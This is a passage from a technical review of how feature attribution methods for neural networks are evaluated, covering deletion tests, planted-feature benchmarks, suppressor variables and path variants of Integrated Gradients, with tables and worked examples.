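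In a larger study, Picard and colleagues also found that the ranking of attribution methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. They ran deletion tests on ResNet-50 with more than 15 methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. They found the same with a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

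Insertion looked steadier on ResNet-50, but this was because the test favoured whichever pixels most quickly made the image resemble the network's training data. The insertion curve begins with a blank image, and on average 80% of the network's score came from images that were still unlike that data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not stabilise the ranking either.

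Filling the hole with realistic content can also make a correct map fail the test. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map highlights the snow. A generative model will probably fill the hole with more snow, so the output will stay high even though the network relies on the highlighted region. Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image for each network that brings its last hidden layer as close to zero as possible. This removed more information than the other replacements did while staying closer to familiar images. It is a reasonable way to define "absent" for a particular network, but it is still one definition among several, and a better compromise between those two goals does not show that the resulting ranking is correct.

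Which methods do best also depends on the kind of data. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) tested whether maps of brain scans picked out the regions a network needed to identify what a person was doing or feeling. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better than the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, although Integrated Gradients had done worse than the gradient when ROAR was used on photographs. The less faithful methods produced maps that agreed better with a standard statistical analysis of the scans, so someone who judged by plausibility would have chosen the wrong methods.

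### A map that explains nothing

Some tests keep the highlighted part of an image instead of deleting it. Average Drop, popular for Grad-CAM and its relatives, multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the network's confidence falls. If $y$ is the confidence on the full image and $o$ the confidence on what remains, the drop is

$$100\times\frac{\max(0,\,y-o)}{y},$$

averaged over many images. Lower is better, on the theory that a good map keeps everything the network needs.

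Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a map to expose the flaw. Fake-CAM gives every pixel a score of 1 except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. Multiplying an image by this map changes one pixel, so the confidence hardly moves. These are the results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

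| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM has a nearly perfect Average Drop. It scores poorly on deletion but well above Grad-CAM on insertion, even though almost all its pixels tie and their order depends only on how the program breaks ties. Axioms don't reliably exclude such maps either. Tomsett and colleagues point out that equal scores for every pixel can add up to the output, vary smoothly with the input and satisfy implementation invariance. The dummy axiom would rule out this map, but only on a network that ignores at least one pixel.

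Poppi and colleagues proposed a replacement, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three numbers: 1 minus the Average Drop, 1 minus the average brightness of the map, and a measure of whether the map stays the same when one recomputes it on the highlighted image. Fake-CAM highlights everything, so the second number is almost zero and so is its ADCC. Five years later, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) defeated the new measure with a map that gives nearly every pixel 0.5. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the network still recognises the dimmed photograph with a drop of 10%, and the map stays the same, the ADCC is

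$$\frac{3}{1/1+1/0.5+1/0.9}\approx 0.73,$$

close to the 0.76 that Grad-CAM++ achieved on VGG-16. ROAD gave the half-bright map a low score, as did the new measure that the study proposes.

### An explanation built to pass the tests

If every test can be gamed separately, one might look for an explanation that does best on all of them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten measures into two groups. Four correlate the summed scores of the removed features with the change in output. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the scores.

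Guo and colleagues prove that if some scores have the highest possible correlation for every collection of sets one might remove, those scores are best on all ten measures. With such scores, a set of features with a larger total score must have at least as large an effect on the output. The $k$ highest-scoring features have the largest total of any $k$ features, so removing them has the largest effect of removing any $k$ features. Since this holds for every $k$, the deletion curve is as low as possible at each step, and the insertion curve is as high as possible.

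They call this optimum a ground truth "from a theoretical perspective". But the theorem assumes that the optimum exists, and often it does not. For the function from the start of this section, $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.5x_3x_4$, removing $x_4$ lowers the output by 0.5 and removing $x_1$ lowers it by 0.4, so $x_4$ needs the higher score. But removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together lowers the output by 0.9, while removing $x_3$ and $x_4$ lowers it by only 0.5, so $x_1$ needs the higher score. No set of scores satisfies both requirements. No single order is best on both curves either. The order with the lowest deletion area, 0.275, has an insertion area of 0.35, compared with 0.55 for the Shapley value. A single product of two features is enough to rule out the optimum, and deep networks contain many interactions between features.

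Guo and colleagues train a second network to produce the scores. They generate maps with existing methods, discard those that do badly on any of ten measures, and train the explainer to imitate the rest. They also train it directly to raise the correlation between summed scores and changes in output. Over 12 tasks with images, text and tables, its average rank on the same ten measures was the best on ten of the tasks and tied for the best on the other two, as one would expect, since it was trained using those measures. LIME and KernelSHAP were also at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only ten samples for each explanation.

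DeepFaith therefore optimises scores on the tests. It would define faithfulness only for functions where the optimum exists, and only after someone has chosen how to remove features and how to measure the change. Guo and colleagues leave those choices to the user. DeepFaith is fast in practice, taking about 3 milliseconds per explanation on ImageNet photographs, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients, because once trained it doesn't run the network it explains. The risk is that if someone randomised the network's weights, DeepFaith would keep producing the same maps until it was retrained.

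### What a deletion study should report

A deletion score can support a narrow claim, such as that replacing one method's top pixels with grey lowers a given network's output faster than replacing random pixels. To let readers check even this, a study has to report which output it measured, what replaced the removed features, how many it removed at each step and in which order, and how it handled ties and negative scores. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores of guided backpropagation, which makes large negative scores count as important, changed its result by more than 8 percentage points at the highest level of removal. Readers also need to know whether any of the competing methods used the same replacement as the test.

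Controls matter more than extra metrics. A random ranking, an edge filter and a nearly uniform map take almost no compute, and if a test ranks any of them above a serious method, researchers should explain why before relying on the test. A study that retrains networks should also report how well a network can predict the class from the masks alone. Blurring every map by the same amount would show whether smoothness determines the ranking.

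Evaluations should report averages with their spread over images, and give results for several ways of replacing the removed features. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) likewise argues for comparing methods across many settings. But an average rank over those settings would hide the most useful information, which is where the ranking reverses. If two methods swap ranks between using black pixels and adding noise, they may measure different things.

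Deletion can still test a theory that predicts the result in advance, as the local-approximation theory of Han and colleagues does for replacing features with zeros and for adding noise to them. A claim that a method is faithful predicts no particular result if it does not specify what replaces the deleted features, so no deletion curve can confirm or refute it.

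## Whether attributions find causes that are already known

In a deletion test, the experimenter alters whatever a method scores highly and then has to interpret the result without knowing which features the network relies on. The experimenter can instead plant a known cause by training a network to rely on a particular object, watermark or word, checking that it does, and only then testing whether each attribution method gives that feature a high score. The check is the hard part, because a network can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly if something else predicts it just as well.

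### Objects pasted into photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared in every kind of scene, which gave 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then removed the objects or the scenes to check which of them each network used. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the object network kept its accuracy and the scene network lost it.

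A good method should therefore give the pasted object a much higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Among the methods that produce saliency maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, and guided backpropagation gave similar scores in both. Yang and Kim also varied how much a dog mattered by adding dogs to between one and ten of the scene classes. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed these drops closely, while the dog's outline stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps.

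Yang and Kim ran two further tests for false alarms. In the first, the object should score lower than the patch of scene it covers, because the scene network was usually more confident without the object. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. In the second, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. Adding the dog should then hardly change the map, but most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80% of images.

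These results are nearly the reverse of what the axioms suggest. Deng and colleagues approve Integrated Gradients and fault Grad-CAM, and Sundararajan and colleagues reject the plain gradient. But the last test is biased against Integrated Gradients because Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores. Suppose that two pixels in the dog's region affect the output only through their difference, $p-q$, and that the dog changes both from 0 to 5, which leaves the output the same. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the pixels 5 and −5, which correctly cancel, but with only the positive score kept, the region would seem to contribute 5. The gradient gives 1 and −1 with or without the dog, so it passes.

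### Artefacts that a network has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network can ignore a planted dog and recognise a bamboo forest by its bamboo. Removing the dog lowers accuracy, but perhaps only because the altered image is unfamiliar. They instead took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they added an artefact to every image in one new class: a watermark, a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Any network that does better than chance on new images must use the artefact. They trained 100 networks this way and used the 70% with accuracy above 95% in the test.

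A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted every pixel that the artefact could have changed as correct, in images of both classes, and measured the share of the total absolute score that fell on those pixels. They expected nearly 100%. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where randomly scattered scores would have averaged about 40%. All the methods did better with some artefacts than with others and tended to find a watermark more easily than its absence. SHAP also worked better on larger watermarks, although auditors most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

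The version of SHAP in this test averages gradients along lines from many baseline images to the input. It is essentially the Expected Gradients of Deng and colleagues, which violates none of their principles. In this test, then, the winning method, SHAP, also satisfied more of the principles than the gradient and Grad-CAM did.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the maps with the Shapley axioms directly. They kept a proportion $r$ of the original labels, so that the bird predicted the label with an accuracy of at most $r$ while the artefact still predicted it perfectly. If $a(S)$ is the accuracy of a perfect classifier given only the features in $S$, the Shapley value of the artefact $M$, with $O$ standing for the rest of the image, is

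$$\tfrac12\bigl[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\bigr]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\bigl[1-0.5+1-r\bigr].$$

The two shares add up to 0.5, so the artefact should receive at least $1.5-r$ of the total. For $r=0.8$ that is 70%. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but the shares for the other artefacts showed no such pattern.

This is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. The calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up one output for one image. Summing the absolute values of scores also exaggerates small effects. Suppose a watermark contributes 5 to the output and a thousand other pixels contribute 0.01 or −0.01 each, in equal numbers. The small contributions cancel, so the watermark alone decides the label. Yet correct scores would put only 5 out of 15, or 33%, on the watermark. High accuracy proves that a network uses the artefact,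 but not that nothing else affects its output.

### Removing the parts of artificial birds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created images of 50 cartoon bird species that differ in beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, using a program that can redraw any bird without one of these parts. They also removed parts at random from half of the 50,000 training images, so the network saw birds with missing parts during training. This removes the main objection to deletion tests. For each of 500 test images, they removed one part at a time and ranked the parts by how far the output for the correct species fell. They then compared this ranking with the one from each explanation. A score of 1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0.5 means they are uncorrelated.

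| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

A different method scored highest on each network. The lead of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 is small given that its score changed by 0.02 when Hesse and colleagues trained the network a second time. Gradient times input scored lowest on all three networks, as the theory of Deng and colleagues predicts. But Grad-CAM, which is flawed according to the same theory, scored higher than Integrated Gradients on two of them.

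The test, though, defines importance as the effect of removing one part from a complete bird, which is occlusion applied to parts. For the function $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.5x_3x_4$ from the deletion tests, this definition ranks $x_3$ and $x_4$ joint first, while the Shapley value ranks $x_1$ first. The rank correlation between the two is one third, so exact Shapley values would score 0.67 on this scale. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the parts as if the network handled each one separately. A score below 1 may therefore reflect interactions between parts rather than an error in the attribution method.

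The methods were better at the easier task of finding which parts mattered at all. On a combined measure of this, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.86 and 0.95. It also distinguished well between species. When applied to two other species that each shared two parts with the bird in the picture, it gave more weight to the right parts at least 91% of the time on every network. Grad-CAM did so 93% of the time on VGG-16 but only 48% on the vision transformer, which is no better than guessing. The best overall result came from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Ancona and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this, because simple sums of scores describe a network better when its features interact less.

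### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word always meant a positive label and another a negative one. In a second version, these words counted only if another word was also present, and in a third version, the order of two words determined the label. Bastings and colleagues added such examples to three real datasets and trained BERT, a transformer language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. On test examples where only the planted words predicted the label, every network trained on the modified data was at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

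They then counted how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. The table averages this count over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of the list | 0.42 | 0.35 |
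| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients does better than the gradient, as the sensitivity axiom suggests. On BERT the order reverses, and the best method satisfies neither completeness nor linearity and can't show which label a word supports. The first two rows also show that the way a word's gradient is reduced to a single number can matter a lot. A gradient of $(3,-3)$ has a length of about 4.2 but a mean of 0, so taking the mean can give a low score to a word to which the network is very sensitive.

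The score of 0.44 for Integrated Gradients on BERT is identical to that of gradient times input, and the two methods match on every one of the nine tests. A likely reason is that BERT rescales each word's list of numbers to a standard size near the start of its calculation. If the path from zero begins before that step, then $f(\alpha x)=f(x)$ for every $\alpha>0$, and

$$\nabla f(\alpha x)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(x).$$

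Every gradient along the path is then a multiple of the gradient at the input, so averaging them cannot change the ranking. This would also explain why, with this baseline, Bastings and colleagues got the same results on BERT whether they explained a probability or the raw score behind it, but different results on the LSTM. The axioms hold for any baseline, so they cannot be used to detect when a baseline is useless for a particular network.

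Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little. The large differences are useful to a developer who suspects that BERT has learned a simple verbal shortcut, and Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find it. Transformers and some other networks use attention weights to combine information from different words, and people sometimes read these weights as attributions, but they look much less promising. Zhou and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention on beer reviews in which only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. The network was over 97% accurate, but these words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

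### Features that cancel noise

All of these tests assume that a feature which says nothing about the label deserves no credit. That assumption can fail even for a linear function. Let $z$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and suppose that the network receives

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2=z.$$

For example, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a suspicious spot on a scan and $x_2$ the brightness of the background, which depends on how the technician set the machine. The network predicts $z$ perfectly by subtracting one from the other, but $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses the noise in another feature.

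If $z=3$ and $d=2$, the input is $(5,2)$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give scores of 5 and −2. The −2 describes the network correctly, because raising $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays fixed lowers the output by the same amount, and a network that ignored $x_2$ would return 5 instead of 3. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people with a bright background are less likely to be ill, because background brightness and illness are unrelated in the data.

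Drawing absent features from the data does not solve the problem. Suppose that $z$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Given only $x_1=5$, the expected output is 2.5, and given only $x_2$ it is 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is then

$$\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(3-2.5)=0.25,$$

which is still not zero, because $x_2$ is informative once $x_1$ is known. A simple statistic does answer the question about the data. The covariance of $x_2$ with the output is zero, while that of $x_1$ equals the variance of $z$.

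*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it has a statistical relationship with the target, and finds that many popular methods do badly by this standard on linear data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for several methods in a problem with two features, and traces the nonzero scores of the suppressor $x_2$ to its correlation with the other feature. It also criticises common measures of faithfulness, which would count $x_2$ as important.

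If faithfulness means agreement with what the network computes, those measures are right to do so. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses $x_2$ needs the nonzero score. The criticism is stronger against people who use attributions to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the model's output without affecting the real condition. A high score for a sensitive attribute is similarly ambiguous because a model may use the attribute only to remove its influence from other features.

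Suppressors also weaken the test of Zhou and colleagues, who argue that pixels outside the altered region cannot contribute to accuracy. A network that has to detect a dimmed centre may compare it with the edges, since the whole photograph could be dark. The centre's brightness is then $z+d$ and the edges' brightness is $d$. A correct map would therefore give the edges a score, even though they carry no information about the label by themselves. Detecting a watermark requires much less comparison with its surroundings, which may partly explain why SHAP behaved best on watermarks.

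### Overlap with a labelled object

Planting a feature requires building a dataset and training a network for the purpose. Many studies instead use existing images in which people have outlined an object or a diseased area, and measure how much of the attribution map falls inside the outline. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) does this for five attribution methods on 11 image networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. For an outline containing $K$ pixels, it measures the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside.

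A random map would on average get the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which makes a useful comparison:

| Images | Share of image inside the outline | Integrated Gradients, range over networks | Grad-CAM, range over networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

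Most of these results are only a little better than chance. Larger networks did not help much. In 90 comparisons within families of networks, the largest network had the best score 11 times, a smaller one matched or beat it 31 times, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. The significant differences were mostly small. Pretraining on other images generally made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently raise the overlap.

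Overlap with the outlined area measures how plausible a map looks, so it cannot show whether attribution improves with scale. On the X-rays of collapsed lungs, a typical network would rank a diseased scan above a healthy one about 86% of the time, but the maps hardly touched the outlined area. The maps could be wrong, or they could be correct because the network was using evidence elsewhere, such as a tube that a doctor inserted to treat the condition. High overlap would be ambiguous too, because a method that highlights any prominent object would achieve it on the pictures of pets.

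### Changing the inside of a language model

Researchers often want to explain a language model's output by the model's internal parts instead of the words of its input. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two versions of a sentence, copies the value of one part from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This measures the part's effect directly, but every part needs its own run, and a model may have many thousands of parts.

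Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from one set of gradients. If a part has the value $h$ in the first run and $h'$ in the second, and $L$ is the output of interest, the estimated effect of copying it is

$$(h'-h)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

This estimate is the gradient multiplied by a change from a baseline, so it misses saturated effects. For $L=1-\max(0,1-h)$, with $h=2$ in the first run and $h'=0$ in the second, copying the second value into the first run lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at $h=2$ is 0. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues proposed a remedy that borrows from Integrated Gradients by averaging the gradient while the whole input moves from one version to the other. In this example, it gives the correct effect of −1.

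Averaging the gradient does not always give a better estimate. Let $L=h_1h_2$, with both parts equal to 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Copying $h_1$ alone from the second run into the first lowers the output by 1, which the plain gradient predicts exactly. The averaged gradient predicts a fall of only one half, because both parts shrink together along the path, whereas the experimenter changes only one. This conflict between completeness and single removals follows from Ancona and colleagues' theorem. No axiom determines which estimate to use, but researchers can choose by patching a sample of parts and comparing the measured effects with both estimates.

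### SHAP on 116 internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made such a comparison for the features of a sparse autoencoder in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was favourable. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They computed attribution scores for the probes' outputs. Then they raised each of 116 features in turn in GPT-2 itself and recorded how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

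They asked separately whether the features with the largest scores have the largest effects, ignoring sign (importance), and whether a feature with a positive score makes "wonderful" more likely (direction). The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are identical here | 0.26 | −0.05 |
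| Linear | The probe's weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times change from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations above 0.25 were statistically significant. So SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of the direction of their effects. The three methods applied to the neural probe agreed more with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed sensibly warn against treating agreement between methods as evidence that they are right.

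The failure on direction has a simpler cause than a fault in SHAP, at least for the linear probe. In one sentence, the score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight and $\mu_j$ its average activity in 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection, which gives

$$w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j).$$

Both averages estimate the same quantity, so the difference between them is mostly sampling error. With a weight of 2 and averages of 0.30 and 0.31, the score is −0.02. With another 100 background sentences, the second average might be 0.29, and the score would be +0.02. The sign is close to random, so the correlation should be near zero.

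Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, because an active feature is usually above its average and its score then has the same sign as its weight. For the linear probe, the correlation for direction among active features was 0.14 with single-sentence scores and −0.31 with averaged scores. For the neural probe, the corresponding correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. For importance, averaged scores did no worse than single-sentence scores with the linear probe and clearly better with the neural probe (0.37 against 0.08). The better way to summarise the scores therefore depends on whether the user wants to know a feature's direction or its importance.

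Even the single-sentence correlations are weak, and the gap between the probe and GPT-2 matters here. The scores for the linear probe are exact Shapley values, so they divide the probe's output as the axioms require. But the probe may give a feature a large weight only because that feature cancels noise in another, as $x_2$ does in $x_1-x_2$, and raising such a feature inside GPT-2 need not affect the model's choice of word. The experiment is good evidence that attributions for a probe are a poor guide to the underlying model, but much weaker evidence about how well SHAP would explain GPT-2's own output.

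Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences so that they knew what had changed. They then measured how well each score picked out the features whose activity the edit had altered, with 0.5 being chance. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a phrase expressing an opinion but 0.52 when they deleted the word that carried the opinion, although GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature switched off by the deletion looks like any other inactive feature in the remaining sentence.

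The choice of baseline also matters for this result. Scores that compare a sentence with the average review do not directly measure what a deletion changed. If the baseline were the original sentence, the linear probe's scores would be each weight times the change in activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled out this baseline because it would make the test trivial, but it would be the right choice for a user who wanted to know what the deletion had changed.

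## Whether better-founded versions of Integrated Gradients explain better

Researchers have proposed many improvements to Integrated Gradients, often with a theory of why the original goes wrong. When a new version does better in tests, the result may not support its theory, because many versions change several things at once and the gain may come from a change that has little to do with the theory. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) varied the parts one at a time and found no consistent benefit from the most elaborate one, paths drawn by generative models.

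The axioms permit all these versions because they fix neither the baseline nor, without further assumptions, the path. If $\gamma(t)$ is any smooth path from the baseline $b$ at $t=0$ to the input $x$ at $t=1$, a path method gives feature $i$ the score

$$a_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

Integrated Gradients is the case in which $\gamma$ is a straight line.

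### Dark pixels and the choice of baseline

On a straight line, $\gamma_i'(t)$ is $x_i-b_i$, so a pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, however much the network relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal.

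Integrated Gradients correctly assigns zero to a pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline, because that pixel cannot account for a difference between the two images. But using black as the baseline wrongly assumes that a black pixel is "absent".

Any constant colour has the same problem, so Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives. One moves every pixel as far as possible from its value in the input, but the result still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy of the input hides information more naturally, but gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise does not favour any colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance. Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces this problem. Expected Gradients takes this average with training images as the baselines.

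Averaging over baselines does not always stop Integrated Gradients from ignoring pixels of a particular colour. For a linear function with weights $w_i$, the average score is $w_i(x_i-\bar b_i)$, where $\bar b_i$ is the average baseline value, so pixels of the average baseline colour get a score of zero. With a nonlinear function, such pixels can get a nonzero score. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=0$, baselines of −1 and 1 average to the input value, but both give a score of −1.

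Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 photographs with Inception V4, an image network. Training images and uniform noise were among the best baselines, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of each map, every baseline did about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline is best, and *IG2* (2024) also reports no consensus.

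### What a different path can change

Two facts about path methods limit what a better path could achieve. To see the first, add up the scores. By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is the rate at which the output changes along the path:

$$\sum_i a_i=\int_0^1\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))\,dt=f(x)-f(b).$$

Changing the path between a fixed baseline and input can only move credit between features, whereas changing the baseline can change the total credit.

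Second, the choice of path matters only where features interact. If $f$ is a sum of separate functions $g_i(x_i)$, like the networks in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, the slope for feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so the feature's score is $g_i(x_i)-g_i(b_i)$ on every path.

The features interact in the function $f=x_1x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the straight-line path gives each feature $\tfrac12$. A path that changes $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is still zero while $x_1$ changes.

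With two features, switching between two paths that do not cross moves credit from one feature to the other by the integral of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the region between the paths. Here that derivative is 1 and the region is a triangle of area $\tfrac12$, so half a unit of credit moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

The kind of path also determines whether an unchanged feature can get credit. If each pixel moves only towards its final value, a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input never changes, so it still scores zero. A path that changes the pixel and then changes it back can give it a nonzero score, but the amount depends on the path. Let $f=x_1x_2$ again, with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight line gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. If the path first raises $x_1$ to 2, then raises $x_2$ to 1 and then returns $x_1$ to 1, the scores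 are −1 and 2. If it raises $x_1$ to 10 instead, they are −9 and 10.

### The case for adaptive and generated paths

The straight-line path in Integrated Gradients changes all pixels in step and can pick up large gradients that have little to do with the object in the picture. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, use the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, their method moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, towards the input. They report less noisy maps and better results than related methods in nearly every experiment.

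A second argument is that the straight line passes through unnatural pictures. The images between a black image and a photograph are darkened copies of the photograph. These may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may be unreliable. Generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, seem to offer a remedy. A diffusion or flow model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The model can also be run backwards from a photograph to produce a noise image for the baseline and a sequence of intermediate pictures for the path.

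This changes the baseline and the path together, and other things can differ too. In the comparisons in *FRInGe* (2026), for example, the tested version of Manifold Integrated Gradients starts and ends at a generative model's reconstructions of the images. It also averages gradients of a probability instead of integrating gradients of the network's raw score. Any of these changes could explain a difference between its results and those of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

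Kavak and Wachinger criticise two other methods based on their published formulas and results. DDPath averages gradients along a path without multiplying by the steps, which breaks completeness. For $f(x)=x$, it returns 1 on every path, even if the input is only ½ above the baseline. DiffIG uses a diffusion model and steers its paths with a predictor trained on the gap between insertion and deletion scores, the same measure used to evaluate it. Without steering, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score, while averaging over more paths brought substantial gains.

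### Optimal transport leads back to the straight line

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic On-Manifold Shapley via Optimal Generative Flows*, made the most ambitious attempt to derive the right path from theory. They proved that once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only acceptable way to divide credit. They then chose the path using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another, in this case random noise into images, with the least total movement. In the first version of the paper, dated March 2026, they presented this as freeing users from choosing a baseline or path.

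Optimal transport with squared distance as the cost pairs starting points with end points and moves each starting point along a path to its end point. Suppose the starting points are 0 and 1 and the end points are 2 and 5. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 5 gives a total squared distance of $4+16=20$, while the other pairing gives $25+1=26$, so the first is optimal.

To find the cheapest path for one pair, write it as the straight line plus a deviation $\xi(t)$ that is zero at both ends. The energy of the movement is

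$$\int_0^1\lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert^2dt=\lVert x-b\rVert^2+\int_0^1\lVert\xi'(t)\rVert^2dt .$$

The cross term vanishes because the deviation starts and ends at zero. The energy is lowest when there is no deviation, so the exact optimal path is a straight line. The method therefore reduces to Integrated Gradients, with optimal transport used only to choose the baseline for each image.

Energy is also a doubtful guide to faithfulness, because its formula does not contain $f$. Moving along the straight line with distance proportional to $t^3$ uses 80% more energy than moving at constant speed, but gives the same scores.

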